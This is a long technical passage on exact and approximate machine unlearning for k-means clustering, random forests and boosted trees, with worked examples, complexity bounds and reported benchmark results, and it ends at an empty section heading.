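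Most programs choose these starting centres, or seeds, with a rule called k-means++. It picks the first seed uniformly at random from the data, then picks each further seed with probability proportional to the point's squared distance from the nearest seed so far, so the seeds tend to lie far apart. For the points 0, 2, 5 and 6 with 0 as the first seed, the squared distances of the other points are 4, 25 and 36, so the second seed is 2 with probability 4/65 (6%), 5 with 38% and 6 with 55%. The expected loss is at most 8(ln k + 2) times the lowest possible loss.

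Each iteration compares n points with k centres in d dimensions, so T iterations take on the order of nkTd operations. Deleting one point from a cluster of 1,000 moves its centre only slightly, but a point in a neighbouring cluster may then be closer to the moved centre and switch clusters. That switch moves both centres in the next iteration, which can cause further switches. Retraining has to compute all these changes, however small.

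### Rounding the centres

Quantised k-means stops small changes from spreading by rounding every centre to a grid. Training works as follows:

1. Choose k seeds with k-means++ and save them.
2. Assign the points to their nearest centres and compute the average of each cluster.
3. Draw a random shift for the grid, which has spacing ε in every dimension, and round each average to the nearest grid point.
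4. Save the averages, the rounded centres, the shift and the cluster sizes.
5. Repeat from step 2 with the rounded centres, up to T times. Stop early if the loss rises, which can happen because of the rounding.

To delete a point, the program checks whether this run would have gone differently without it:

1. If the point was a seed, retrain from scratch.
2. Otherwise go through the saved iterations in order. In each one, find the cluster that contained the point, take the point out of the average, and round the new average with the saved shift.
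3. If the rounded centre differs from the saved one, retrain from scratch. If not, save the corrected average and size, and go on to the next iteration.

If every rounded centre survives, the model stays as it was.

The check needs to cover only one cluster per iteration. As long as the rounded centres have not changed, every remaining point goes to the same cluster as before, so only the average that included the deleted point can differ.

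For example, suppose a cluster on a line holds 1,000 points with an average of 0.413. The grid spacing is 0.05, and the shift has put grid points at 0.01, 0.06, ..., 0.41, 0.46 and so on. The program rounds 0.413 to 0.41. If someone asks to delete a point at 0.95, the cluster's sum falls from 413 to 412.05, and the new average is 412.05/999, or about 0.4125. This also rounds to 0.41, so the centre does not change.

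If the average had been 0.4352, the program would have rounded it to 0.46, since the midpoint between the grid points 0.41 and 0.46 is 0.435. Deleting the point at 0.95 would then lower the average to 0.4347, which rounds to 0.41, so the program would have to retrain.

The shift is random because a fixed grid would fail on some datasets. If an average lay almost exactly on a midpoint between grid points, many deletions would make it round to a different one. With a random shift, this is unlikely for any dataset. Ullah and colleagues later treated quantised k-means as a special case of their noisy training, with the random grid in place of the noise. Ginart and colleagues also prove that the updated model has the same distribution as a retrained one, but the proof depends on how the program redraws its random numbers when it has to retrain.

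### Small clusters

A single point has more influence on a small cluster, so small clusters would often force retraining. Ginart and colleagues therefore add a balance correction. They set a minimum size s = γn/k, where n/k is the average cluster size and γ is a fraction, 0.2 in their experiments. If a cluster has only b points and b is less than s, its centre becomes

(b × average + (s − b) × previous centre)/s.

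This amounts to filling up the cluster with copies of its previous centre. With 100,000 points, five clusters and γ = 0.2, s is 4,000. A cluster of 1,000 points with an average of 0.8 and a previous centre of 0.6 is filled up with 3,000 copies of 0.6, so its new centre is (800 + 1,800)/4,000 = 0.65. Each point has a weight of 1/4,000 instead of 1/1,000, but the centre moves only a quarter of the way from 0.6 to the cluster's average of 0.8.

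The paper's appendix contains two errors in these formulas. The printed balance correction omits the division by s, which would put the centre in this example at 2,600. The printed deletion step subtracts the point divided by the old cluster size without adjusting for the smaller number of points, so deleting a point that lies on the centre would move the centre towards zero.

The printed procedure also leaves out two checks. The first concerns the minimum size s, which depends on n, so a deletion slightly changes the correction for every small cluster, including those that never contained the point. The second concerns the early stopping rule, which compares losses that include the deleted point. Because losses are sums, a program could save them and subtract the point's share.

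### How often a centre changes

Ginart and colleagues bound the probability that a deletion changes a centre. They scale every coordinate to lie between 0 and 1, so no two points are more than √d apart. The balance correction ensures that every average is taken over at least γn/k points, so deleting one point moves an average by at most about k√d/(γn).

With a random shift, the chance that a rounding boundary lies within a distance r of the average is 2r/ε in one dimension and at most 2dr/ε in d dimensions. The point belongs to one cluster in each of T iterations. Putting these together, the probability that deleting m points (none of them seeds) changes any rounded centre is at most

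2mTkd^(3/2)/(εγn).

For one deletion from a million points in the plane, with five clusters, ten iterations, ε = 0.05 and γ = 0.2, this is about 2.8%.

The bound is very pessimistic because it assumes that every deleted point lies as far as possible from its centre. For a single deletion, it is between about 25 and 2,900 with the settings that Ginart and colleagues' rules of thumb give for their six datasets. A probability can't exceed 1, so these values don't limit the chance of retraining. The bound is more useful for showing how the method scales. Doubling the number of points halves it, and quadrupling the number of dimensions multiplies it by eight.

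It also explains why the expected time per deletion need not grow with the dataset. The check takes on the order of kTd operations. Retraining takes n times as many, but its probability is proportional to 1/n, so n cancels out. For m deletions, Ginart and colleagues prove an expected total of order m²d^(5/2)/ε. The total grows with m² because the proof uses a deliberately loose bound, assuming that if any of the m deletions changes a centre, the program retrains for all of them.

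The saved state takes on the order of kTd numbers. For the largest dataset in the experiments, with k = 11 clusters, T = 10 iterations and d = 115 dimensions, the saved state is about 27,000 numbers, while the dataset has 117 million. The program still has to keep the data in case it must retrain.

### Splitting the data

Divide-and-conquer k-means limits how much of the training run depends on any one point. The program sends each point to one of w groups at random and runs ordinary k-means on each group. It then runs k-means on the resulting wk centres to get the final k centres. This forms a tree with the groups as leaves and the last clustering as the root. Ginart and colleagues also describe deeper trees but tested only this two-level version.

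To delete a point, the program removes it from its leaf, clusters that leaf again, replaces the leaf's old centres at the root and clusters the root again. The other leaves stay as they are. The program assigned each point to a leaf independently, so removing one point doesn't affect where the others would go in a retraining run, as long as the deletion requests don't depend on which points are in which leaf.

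The number of leaves must also stay the same. Ginart and colleagues set it to n^0.3, rounded to a power of two, so a deletion rarely changes it. When one does, the program retrains.

The largest dataset has 1,018,298 points and gets 64 leaves of about 15,900 points each. The root clusters 64 × 11 = 704 centres, so a deletion processes about 16,600 points, roughly 1/61 of the dataset. With more leaves, each leaf is smaller but the root is larger, and the two are equal when the number of leaves, w, is √(n/k). For this dataset, that would be about 300 leaves and about 6,700 points processed per deletion. In a test on a smaller dataset, where √(n/k) is about 46, deletions were fastest with 32 to 64 leaves. However, more leaves tend to make the clustering worse, which is a reason to use fewer than the number that makes deletion fastest.

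### The fastest possible deletion

Ginart and colleagues compare methods by their amortised time per deletion request, which is the total time to train once on n points and process a stream of m requests, divided by m.

Training on n points has to read each one at least once, so even if deletions took no time, the amortised time over m deletion requests would be at least on the order of n/m per request. Retraining after each request takes on the order of n. With a million points and 1,000 requests, the two differ by a factor of 1,000. Ginart and colleagues call an algorithm deletion efficient if it reaches n/m, up to a constant factor. The bound does not cover methods such as nearest neighbours, which do nothing at training time.

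For a fixed number of dimensions, quantised k-means has an amortised time of order n/m + m/ε. It is deletion efficient as long as m² is at most about εn. With a million points and ε = 0.05, that allows around 220 requests. A finer grid places the centres more accurately but allows fewer requests, about 30 in this example if ε = 0.001.

In theory, divide-and-conquer k-means is fastest with about √n leaves, which gives an amortised time of order n/m + √n. It is then deletion efficient for up to about √n requests, or 1,000 for a million points. For longer streams, both methods can still be much faster than retraining, but they no longer match the lower bound.

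### Six datasets and a thousand deletions

Ginart and colleagues trained on five public datasets and an artificial one, then deleted 1,000 random points one at a time. The public datasets describe single cells (Celltype), forest terrain (Covtype), handwritten digits (MNIST), hand postures and the network traffic of an internet-connected doorbell (Botnet). The artificial dataset, Gaussian, consists of five round clouds of points. In the table, a loss ratio of 1.1 means the loss was 10% higher than with ordinary k-means. "Rounded" means quantised k-means and "split" means divide-and-conquer k-means.

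| Dataset | Points | Dimensions | Speedup, rounded | Speedup, split | Loss ratio, rounded | Loss ratio, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celltype | 12,009 | 10 | 163 | 15.6 | 1.16 | 1.44 |
| Covtype | 15,120 | 52 | 13.5 | 13.0 | 1.03 | 1.02 |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 784 | 2.2 | 25.4 | 1.11 | 1.01 |
| Postures | 74,975 | 15 | 64 | 22.8 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Gaussian | 100,000 | 25 | 526 | 34.5 | 1.02 | 1.00 |
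| Botnet | 1,018,298 | 115 | 584 | 70.9 | 1.02 | 1.12 |

The abstract reports an average speedup of over 100 times across the two methods. The average is about 226 times for quantised k-means and 30 times for divide-and-conquer k-means. The timings include the first training run, so even a method that deleted points instantly would have a speedup of only about 1,000 times.

Quantised k-means was fastest on datasets where it rarely had to retrain. On Botnet, initial training and all 1,000 deletions together took less than twice as long as one ordinary training run. On MNIST, they took as long as about 450 training runs, which suggests that nearly half the requests led to retraining.

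The difference comes mostly from the number of dimensions. MNIST has 784, one for each pixel, and a centre changes if the rounded value of even one coordinate changes. MNIST also has the most dimensions relative to its number of points, followed by Covtype, and rounding helped least on these two datasets. For MNIST, the rule of thumb gives a coarse grid spacing of 1/8. The theory guarantees a loss close to that of ordinary k-means only if the spacing is well below 1/√d, which is about 1/28 here. The loss on MNIST was 11% higher than that of ordinary k-means.

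The speedup from splitting the data depends mainly on the share of the points that a deletion has to process, and much less on the dimension. For Botnet, the calculated share is 1/61, which fits the measured 71-fold speedup fairly well.

Celltype had the highest loss ratios with both methods. Its clusters differ greatly in size, and the root of the tree gives every centre from a leaf the same weight, however many points it represents. *Machine Unlearning of Federated Clusters* (Pan, Sima and colleagues, 2022) reports a loss ratio of 1.46 on Celltype for an adapted version of divide-and-conquer k-means, and 1.14 for a method that weights each centre by its number of points. Ginart and colleagues had suggested such weights as an extension. They had also expected splitting to suit very unbalanced data better than rounding, but splitting did worse on Celltype.

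The three methods were also close on two other measures of quality for most datasets. The clearest exception was the Gaussian data, where agreement between the clusters and the true groups, on a scale up to 1, was 0.32 for ordinary k-means and for splitting but 0.25 for rounding.

The measured deletions cover only the clustering, not the steps before it. For Celltype, a principal component analysis, which combines correlated measurements, had reduced 23,433 measurements per cell to ten before clustering. This analysis uses all the cells, so complete deletion would have to update it too. Ginart and colleagues discuss the similar case of scaling each coordinate by its smallest and largest values. They suggest retraining in the rare case that someone deletes one of those extreme points.

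Tuning ε or w on the data raises the same problem as choosing λ in ridge regression. They therefore set ε and w by formulas that use only the numbers of points, clusters and dimensions. Where tuning is unavoidable, they suggest using data that people are unlikely to ask to have deleted.

### Four design principles

From the two algorithms and earlier work, Ginart and colleagues draw four principles for systems that can delete data quickly.

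- Linearity means computing with sums, from which a program can subtract a point. Least squares is the standard example. It works best when fixed features already make the relationship in the data close to linear.
- Laziness means leaving the computation until someone asks for a prediction, as nearest-neighbour methods do. Deletion is then trivial, but predictions are slower and the data must stay available.
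- Modularity means letting each part of the computation depend on only one part of the data, as the leaves do in divide-and-conquer k-means. It needs enough data for each part to show the overall structure.
- Quantisation means rounding the model so that small changes in the data usually leave it the same. It suits models with few parameters relative to the number of points.

Ginart and colleagues propose combining quantised k-means with linear regression by clustering the data and fitting a separate regression in each cluster. If a deletion leaves the clusters unchanged, the system has to update only the regression for the deleted point's cluster, which it can do by subtracting that point's contribution. They also suggest rounding or randomising the splits in a decision tree and rounding the training steps of neural networks.

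### Later work on clustering

Quantised k-means was later used to choose examples for a large language model's prompt. Such a model can often do a new task without any change to its parameters if its prompt includes a few solved examples. For some tasks, varied examples work better, so one existing method clusters all the available examples and picks the one nearest to each centre. Deleting an example then means clustering again, because it may have affected the choice even if it was not picked.

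In *Unlearnable Algorithms for In-context Learning*, Muresanu, Thudi and colleagues (2024) replaced the clustering step with quantised k-means, using a spacing of 0.05, and found similar accuracy on the tasks they tested. The deletion covers only the examples for the new task, not the language model's training data. Longer prompts also make each answer more expensive. On a sports task, a two-example prompt was cheaper overall than retraining a fine-tuned model only if there were fewer than about 5,200 questions per deletion request.

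Tavory and colleagues point out that refitting k-means after removing a single point can change the cluster of every other point, so they fit their bins on a small subset when whole examples must be deletable.

Pan and colleagues studied federated clustering, in which the data stay with several clients, such as hospitals, and a server combines their summaries. Each client runs the k-means++ seeding without Lloyd's iterations. The seeds are data points, so deleting any other point leaves them valid. If a seed is deleted, the client keeps the seeds chosen before it and redraws it and all later seeds from the remaining points.

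A randomly chosen point has probability k/n of being one of the k seeds, where n is the number of points. If the deleted point is a seed, redrawing the seeds takes on the order of nkd operations, so the expected time per deletion is of order k²d, regardless of n. Outliers take longer to delete on average because k-means++ is more likely to choose distant points as seeds. Across seven datasets, the method was on average 84 times faster than full retraining.

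The procedure as printed has a gap. Each client reports its seeds and the number of points nearest to each seed, and it sends new counts only after redrawing a seed. But deleting any point lowers one of the counts by 1. Unless the client updates that count, the server's centres still depend on the deleted point.

*Machine Unlearning for Federated Socially Fair k-Means Clustering* (Reddy, S K and colleagues, 2026) uses an objective that is harder to update. People are divided into two groups, such as men and women, and the aim is to minimize the average squared distance for whichever group is worse off. Each record is weighted by 1 divided by the size of its group, so deleting one woman's record changes the weight of every other woman's record, including those at hospitals that received no deletion request.

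One solution is for each hospital to summarise each group separately, without using the overall group sizes. Only the server applies the weights, so a deletion at one hospital leaves the other hospitals' summaries valid. The program then repeats the rest of the training with the same random numbers as before. It stores sums as whole numbers to avoid rounding errors. In the two main sets of tests, the results matched retraining exactly in all 810 comparisons.

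How much time this saved depended on what was deleted:

| Deletion | Rounds of refinement after seeding | Speedup over retraining |
|---|---|---|
| All records of one client | 0 | 35.8 |
| All records of one client | 1 | 2.4 |
| All records of one client | 2 | 1.7 |
| Individual records | 5 to 40 | about 1.06 |

The refinement rounds resemble Lloyd's iterations, and the program does not round the centres to a coarse grid in between. A deletion can therefore move every centre, so the program has to reassign every remaining record in each round. Skipping refinement makes deletion much faster, but the worse-off group's loss was 18% to 62% higher without it than after two rounds.

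Reddy and colleagues tried to avoid some of the reassignment by saving each record's distances to its nearest and second-nearest centres. Suppose these are 3 and 5. If the nearest centre has moved by 0.5 and no other centre by more than 1, the record must stay in the same cluster, because its own centre is at most 3.5 away and every other centre is at least 4 away. But this test avoided only about 1% of the assignments, and the extra checking took up most or all of the time saved by reusing summaries.

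## How can a random forest be made to forget an example?

Training chooses each question in a decision tree by looking at all the examples that reach it, so deleting one example can change the tree's structure. Cao and Yang had no exact way to handle this. Brophy and Lowd's forests, called DaRE (data removal-enabled), use a check similar to the one in quantised k-means. They store enough counts to test whether each question would still be the best choice without the deleted example. If a question fails the test, the program rebuilds the tree only from that question down.

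### How a tree chooses its questions

Each question, or split, compares one attribute of an example with a threshold, such as whether a patient's age is at most 60. Examples that meet the condition go left and the others go right. Training starts with all the examples at the root, the top of the tree. The algorithm picks the split that best separates the labels, then does the same within each of the two groups. A branch ends in a leaf when all its examples have the same label or when it reaches a maximum depth. The splits send a new example down to a leaf, and the training labels there determine the prediction.

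A common measure of separation is the Gini index. Let a split send n_L of a node's n examples to the left and n_R to the right, and let p_L and p_R be the shares of positive labels in the two groups. Then

G = (n_L/n)(1 − p_L² − (1 − p_L)²) + (n_R/n)(1 − p_R² − (1 − p_R)²).

Each bracket is the chance that two examples drawn at random from a group, with replacement, have different labels. It is 0 if all the labels are the same and 0.5 if the group is evenly mixed, so a lower G is better.

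A random forest trains many trees and averages their predictions. The trees differ because each node considers only a few randomly chosen attributes. Brophy and Lowd use √p of the p attributes, rounded down.

### One node and two deletions

Suppose 20 patients reach a node, and the tree has to predict which patients will be readmitted to hospital. The node has two candidate splits:

| Split | Yes | No | Gini index |
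|---|---|---|---|
| Age at most 60 | 12 patients, 3 readmitted | 8 patients, 7 readmitted | 0.3125 |
| Blood pressure at most 140 | 10 patients, 2 readmitted | 10 patients, 8 readmitted | 0.3200 |

The age split scores slightly better. A 70-year-old patient who was readmitted then asks for their data to be deleted. The effect on the node depends on that patient's blood pressure.

| | Age split | Blood pressure split | Best split |
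|---|---|---|---|
| Before the deletion | 0.3125 | 0.3200 | Age |
| After deleting a patient with a pressure of 155 | 0.327 | 0.332 | Age |
| After deleting a patient with a pressure of 125 | 0.327 | 0.262 | Blood pressure |

The patient with a pressure of 125 was readmitted despite low pressure, which made them an exception to the blood pressure rule. Without this patient, the rule fits better and now scores higher than the age split.

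If the age split remains, the group of 12 younger patients stays the same and the group of 8 older patients shrinks to 7. The deletion then continues in the older patients' branch. If the blood pressure split replaces the age split, new groups of 9 and 10 replace the groups of 12 and 8. Their members are different, so training has to choose every split beneath this node again. When this happens at the root, the whole tree has to be rebuilt.

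A program that saved only the finished tree would have to reread the data to tell the two cases apart, starting with all n examples at the root. It could skip the branches that the deleted example never entered, but Brophy and Lowd calculate that this reduces the work by at most a factor equal to the depth of the tree, which was 10 to 20 in their experiments.

### What a DaRE forest stores

At each node that picks the best split, a DaRE tree stores how many examples it has and how many are positive. For every candidate threshold, it also stores how many examples go left and how many of those are positive. In the example, the node stores 20 and 10, the age split 12 and 3, and the blood pressure split 10 and 2. Subtraction gives the counts for the right-hand groups. All of these counts are sums of ones and zeros, as in the naive Bayes spam filter, so the program can delete a patient by lowering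 the counts that include that patient by 1 and recompute each Gini index without reading any other patient's record. Utgoff, Berkman and Clouse had already described in 1997 how to restructure an existing decision tree instead of growing a new one.

A numerical attribute can have thousands of possible thresholds, and storing counts for all of them would take a lot of memory. DaRE therefore draws k thresholds at random for each attribute, with k between 5 and 50 in the experiments. It draws only from thresholds that could be optimal, which lie halfway between two neighbouring values that occur with different labels. If the patients closest to 60 are a 57-year-old who was not readmitted and a 63-year-old who was, 60 is a valid threshold. If neither was readmitted, moving the threshold up or down would improve the split, so DaRE excludes 60.

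Deleting an example, such as the 57-year-old, can make a threshold invalid. To detect this, each node also stores the counts at the two neighbouring values. When a threshold becomes invalid, the program draws a replacement from the remaining data. Brophy and Lowd's theorem that deletion is exact depends on the claim that this replacement gives the same distribution as drawing all k thresholds afresh.

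Each leaf stores pointers to the training examples that ended there. When the program has to rebuild part of a tree, it collects the examples from the leaves in that part.

Rebuilding takes longest near the root, where the nodes hold the most examples, so DaRE can fill the top layers with random nodes. Each random node splits on a randomly chosen attribute, at a random threshold between that attribute's smallest and largest values, without using the labels. It needs rebuilding only if a deletion leaves one of its two sides empty. Trees made entirely of random nodes would be the easiest to update, but they predict badly. On Higgs, a dataset of particle physics measurements, such trees classified 60.8% of the test examples correctly, compared with 74.4% for a DaRE forest without random nodes.

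Leaving out bootstrapping also avoids a mismatch with the distribution that retraining would produce. A tree's bootstrap sample of n rows may contain the deleted row zero, one or several times, so removing its copies leaves a varying number of rows, whereas retraining would always draw exactly n − 1.

### Following a deletion down the tree

To delete an example, the program does the following in every tree:

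1. Start at the root and subtract the example from the node's counts.
2. If the node is random, check that both sides still contain examples. If one is empty, draw a new threshold, or a new attribute if the old one now has the same value for everyone, and rebuild everything below.
3. If the node picks the best split, replace any invalid thresholds and compute the Gini index of every candidate again. If a different split is now best, collect the remaining examples from the leaves below, divide them by the new split, rebuild both sides and stop.
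4. If the split has not changed, move to the side that the deleted example went to and repeat.
5. At a leaf, remove the example from the list and correct the prediction.

For a request that names several examples, the program follows all the branches that contain them and rebuilds each node at most once.

### Time and memory

Brophy and Lowd give bounds for each operation. T is the number of trees, d_max the maximum depth, and a the number of attributes that each node considers. A node at depth d holds m examples.

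| Operation | Order of growth |
|---|---|
| Training the forest | T a n d_max |
| Deleting one example from one tree, if the tree keeps its structure and thresholds | a k d_max |
| Extra time if a node needs new thresholds | m log m |
| Extra time to rebuild everything below a node | a m (d_max − d) |
| Memory for the forest | k a 2^d_max T + nT |

The bound on training time is the same as for an ordinary random forest. For Higgs, the largest dataset in the experiments, the forest has 50 trees of depth up to 20, with k = 10, a = 5 and 8.8 million training examples, so the bound is 44 billion operations. Deleting an example that changes no split takes about 50,000 operations across all the trees, 880,000 times fewer.

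The measured speedup was much smaller. Retraining took 1.3 hours, while deleting an example from a forest with three random layers took an average of 0.283 seconds, which is over 17,000 times faster. Most of the deletion time probably went into the minority of deletions that required new thresholds or a rebuild. In the worst case, a deletion changes the split at the root of every tree and takes as long as retraining. This is unlikely, because the trees consider different attributes at the root and removing one example usually doesn't change which split is best.

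Memory use is a more serious drawback. The Higgs training data take up about 1 gigabyte, and an ordinary scikit-learn forest takes up 1.3 gigabytes. The DaRE forest takes up 44 gigabytes, of which 39 are counts stored at the nodes. With k at 25 or more, it no longer fit in the test machine's 70 gigabytes. Retraining also requires keeping the data, so Brophy and Lowd count both data and model for each method. By that measure, DaRE needed 6 to 26 times as much memory, depending on the dataset.

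### How fast the deletions were

Brophy and Lowd tested DaRE on 13 real datasets and a synthetic one, with tasks such as predicting surgical complications, flight delays and spam tweets. They counted how many examples DaRE could delete in the time one full retraining took.

In the first test, they deleted random examples. In the second, called worst-of-1000, they drew 1,000 random candidates before each deletion and deleted the one that would cause the most rebuilding. The table gives the geometric mean speedup over the 14 datasets, with the range in brackets. To decide how many layers to make random, they made more layers random until the cross-validation error had grown by more than a set tolerance.

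| Extra error allowed for random layers | Random deletions | Worst-of-1000 deletions |
|---|---|---|
| No random layers | 257 (6 to 12,232) | 52 (5 to 626) |
| 0.1% | 366 (10 to 9,735) | 79 (8 to 1,106) |
| 0.25% | 494 (13 to 17,044) | 102 (8 to 961) |
| 0.5% | 681 (68 to 22,011) | 139 (33 to 950) |
| 1% | 1,272 (145 to 35,856) | 263 (47 to 1,476) |

Brophy and Lowd report that deletion is typically 100 to 10,000 times faster than retraining, with a loss of less than 1% in predictive performance. This holds on most datasets when examples are deleted at random, but on the least favourable dataset the forest without random layers was only 6 times faster. With entropy instead of the Gini index as the measure of separation, the smallest speedup was 81 times and the average was 715 times.

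The speedups are relative to Brophy and Lowd's own training program, which ran on a single processor core, so a faster retraining program would narrow the gap. Worst-of-1000 is also milder than a true worst case, since someone who could search the whole training set might find worse examples. The test measures only speed, and the basic exactness guarantee does not cover requests that depend on the model, as these do.

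DaRE lost little accuracy. Without random layers, it scored within 0.2 percentage points of scikit-learn's forest on 9 of the 14 datasets and clearly better on 4 others. Adding random layers reduced accuracy slowly at first. On a dataset of bank marketing calls, making the top ten layers random raised the test error by only about 0.35%.

Deleting an example changes the best split more often at deep nodes, because each example has more weight in a small group, but rebuilding the subtree there takes little time. The random layers are at the top, where the best split changes less often but rebuilding takes much longer.

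Brophy and Lowd chose the number of trees, the depth and k by cross-validation on the training data. The deletion is therefore exact only for fixed settings, as with the penalty λ in ridge regression.

### Preparing for splits that might flip

HedgeCut, which Schelter, Grafberger and Dunning published in 2021, does more of the work in advance. It uses extremely randomised trees, in which each node compares only a few random thresholds. During training, HedgeCut checks whether a fixed number of deletions could change a node's best split. According to *Machine Unlearning for Random Forest via Method of Images* (2025), it then treats two kinds of node differently:

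- At a robust node, no permitted set of deletions can change the split. A deletion only updates the statistics.
- At a non-robust node, HedgeCut has already built alternative subtrees. If deletions make another split better, it switches to the matching alternative.

The node with 20 patients is non-robust because a single deletion can change which split is best. HedgeCut would build one subtree for the age split and another for the blood pressure split, and keep both up to date.

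Switching is much faster than rebuilding, and a deletion takes about 100 microseconds. HedgeCut also doesn't need to keep the training data, whereas DaRE needs it for rebuilding. Brophy and Lowd count HedgeCut among the exact methods.

The main drawback is that the operator has to set the maximum number of deletions before training. *DynFrs* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports that HedgeCut supports the removal of only 0.1% of the training set, which is 32 deletions for a dataset with 32,561 examples. At UK Biobank's rate of full withdrawals, a forest trained on all the participants could have run for at least six years before it needed retraining, but a company that receives thousands of requests a month would reach the limit much sooner.

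HedgeCut was also less accurate than DaRE in Wang and colleagues' tests, by 0.7 to 2.5 percentage points on the seven datasets where they could run both.

### Putting each example in fewer trees

In a DaRE forest every tree contains every example, so a deletion has to visit every tree. Wang and colleagues reduce this work by giving each example to a random share q of the trees. With 100 trees and q = 0.1, an example is in exactly 10 trees, and each tree holds about a tenth of the data. Retraining those 10 trees takes about 1/100 of the work of retraining a forest in which every tree holds all the data. In general, the fraction is about q². The choice of trees for one example doesn't depend on the other examples, so a deletion leaves the rest of the allocation valid, which avoids the problem with bootstrapping.

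Like HedgeCut, DynFrs uses extremely randomised trees, and like DaRE it stores counts for every candidate split. When a deletion changes the best split, DynFrs can postpone the rebuild by dropping the subtree and marking the node. When a prediction next passes through that node, DynFrs rebuilds only the path needed for that prediction and moves the mark to the neighbouring branches. Further deletions that reach a marked node stop there, since the later rebuild will use the updated data.

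Even with postponement switched off, DynFrs was 22 to 523 times faster than DaRE on single deletions. On six of nine datasets, its accuracy with q = 0.2 was the highest or joint highest of the models tested. In the tests that varied q, which covered two datasets, accuracy dropped sharply below q = 0.1.

Wang and colleagues state a theorem that deletion from DynFrs is exact. They also found that updated and retrained forests had nearly identical accuracy after various shares of the data were deleted. As in Cao and Yang's tests, matching accuracy adds little support for exactness, so the claim rests on the proof.

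### Boosted trees

The trees in a random forest do not depend on one another. Gradient boosting, which is just as widely used for tabular data, trains trees one after another, and each new tree tries to predict the errors the earlier ones left.

Suppose two younger patients stayed in hospital for 2 and 4 days, and two older ones for 6 and 12 days. The first tree splits by age and predicts the average of each group, 3 and 9. The errors are −1, 1, −3 and 3, and the second tree trains on those. Now the patient who stayed for 12 days asks for their data to be deleted. The first tree may keep its split, but its prediction for older patients falls from 9 to 6. The error for the patient who stayed 6 days changes from −3 to 0, so the second tree has a different training target for a patient who did not request deletion. Its predictions change, and so do the errors that the third tree trains on.

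Boosted trees also have the problem of adaptive queries. The counts or sums stored in the first tree are easy to correct, but those in later trees are computed from prediction errors that depend on the first tree's old predictions. Brophy and Lowd mentioned boosted trees as a possible extension of DaRE, but storing counts at the nodes is not enough to make deletion both exact and fast.

Lin, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Online Gradient Boosting Decision Tree*, go through the trees in order, subtract the deleted examples' share from the stored sums, and rebuild a subtree if its split should change. Two shortcuts save time, and each makes the result differ from retraining:

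- The program doesn't correct the errors of the remaining examples until it has to rebuild something. Until then, it chooses splits using outdated errors.
- It tolerates splits that are slightly worse than the best. With the default settings, it considers 103 of 1,024 possible thresholds and keeps the old split as long as it ranks among the best 11.

Lin and colleagues aim for a model as close as possible to the retrained one, so their method is approximate unlearning. The second shortcut matters most for large deletion requests. They found that removing one example usually leaves the best split unchanged, but removing 0.1% to 1% of the data changes it in most cases.

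They checked the deletions with a backdoor, a pattern planted in some training examples that makes the model give a chosen answer whenever it appears. Before deletion, the backdoor worked 100% of the time on all four datasets. The table compares its success rate after deletion with its success rate in a model that never saw the planted examples.

| Dataset | Never trained on the planted examples | Trained, then deleted |
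|---|---|---|
| Optdigits | 8.9% | 9.7% |
| Pendigits | 4.0% | 5.6% |
| Letter | 1.4% | 3.5% |
| Covtype | 47.8% | 51.7% |

Lin and colleagues conclude that the deletion removed the backdoor. It clearly removed almost all of the effect, but the rate is slightly higher after deletion on every dataset. This could be chance or a small remainder of the deleted examples' influence.

Their earlier method, from 2023, also works from saved sums. Wang and colleagues call it approximate because it cannot fully remove the deleted data's influence. *FUTURE* (2025), a method for any weighted vote of trees, likewise aims to approximate the retrained model.

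DeltaBoost, another system from 2023, weakens the dependence between trees by training each one on a separate part of the data, so each example directly affects only one tree. But that tree's predictions still determine the errors that later trees learn from. Getting the same model as retraining would require keeping only the trees built before the affected one and rebuilding the rest, which saves only about half the work on average. Lin and colleagues say that dividing the data may also reduce accuracy. In their tests, DeltaBoost allocated about 410 gigabytes of memory for a dataset of 2.5 million examples and ran out of memory on one of 5.5 million.

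SISA is an exact method for boosted trees that trains a separate model on each part of the data and combines their predictions. Mercuri and colleagues note that its simplest form works for any model, including decision trees. With 20 parts, deleting an example means retraining one boosted model on a twentieth of the data. But each model learns from far fewer examples, and accuracy falls as the number of parts grows. *Machine Unlearning for the XGBoost Model with Network Intrusion Datasets* (2026), a paper on a popular boosting program, gives SISA and DaRE, which is for forests, as its examples of exact methods that avoid full retraining.

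The other exact option is to retrain in full, which for boosted trees can be surprisingly quick. Lin and colleagues timed deletions from a version of the Higgs data with 5.5 million training examples, using one processor thread:

| Examples deleted | Lin and colleagues' 2023 method | Their 2025 method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 s | 3.4 s |
| 5,500 (0.1%) | 55 s | 19 s |
| 55,000 (1%) | 251 s | 81 s |

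On the same data, training from scratch took 2,230 seconds with XGBoost, 211 seconds with LightGBM, and 14 seconds with ThunderGBM, which ran on a graphics processor. For a single deletion, the approximate update was about four times faster than the quickest retraining. For 5,500 deletions at once, retraining on the graphics processor was faster than the update and, unlike the update, exact.

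## When may a deletion reuse the original run's random choices?

Quantised k-means, DaRE forests and noisy gradient descent all save time by checking whether the old run would have gone differently without the deleted example and, if not, keeping the result, including the random choices behind it. A deletion is exact only if the kept and recomputed results together have the same distribution as the results of retraining. The published proofs for quantised k-means and DaRE both have a gap at this point, and both gaps are simple to repair.

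### Using the same random numbers again

Any randomised learning algorithm A can be written as a fixed function f of the data D and a list of random numbers U, so that A(D) = f(D, U). Let D−i be the data without point i. If the program draws U independently of the data, and the deletion request does not depend on U, then f(D−i, U) has the same distribution as A(D−i), so recomputing with the old random numbers is exact. Reddy and colleagues' federated clustering reuses its random numbers in this way.

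Reusing the original run's random numbers after a deletion need not give the same result. Suppose an algorithm picks one of the numbers 2, 4 and 9 at random. A program can draw a random u between 0 and 1 and pick 2 if u is below 1/3, 9 if it is above 2/3, and 4 otherwise. If someone deletes 2, the program can reuse u by picking 4 if u is below 1/2 and 9 otherwise. This deletion is exact, but it changes the result half the time. The result changes when u is below 1/3, because the old pick was 2, and when u is between 1/2 and 2/3, because the pick moves from 4 to 9. In a list of a million numbers, deleting the first one would still change the pick half the time.

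Alternatively, the program can give each number a random ticket and pick the number with the lowest ticket. Deleting 2 then changes the pick only if 2 had the lowest ticket, which happens one time in three, or one time in a million for the long list. The two programs have identical distributions before and after the deletion, and differ only in how often a deletion leaves the result unchanged.

In probability theory, a coupling runs two random procedures on shared random numbers to compare their results outcome by outcome. The ticket program couples training and retraining so that their results nearly always agree.

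A deletion can fail to match retraining if the program uses the old random numbers to decide whether to keep a result, then starts again with new ones if the result fails. The old numbers that fail this check would have led to particular results on the remaining data. A fresh run instead draws from the full range of possible results, so those particular results become rarer than they would be under retraining.

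### A centre that rounds the other way

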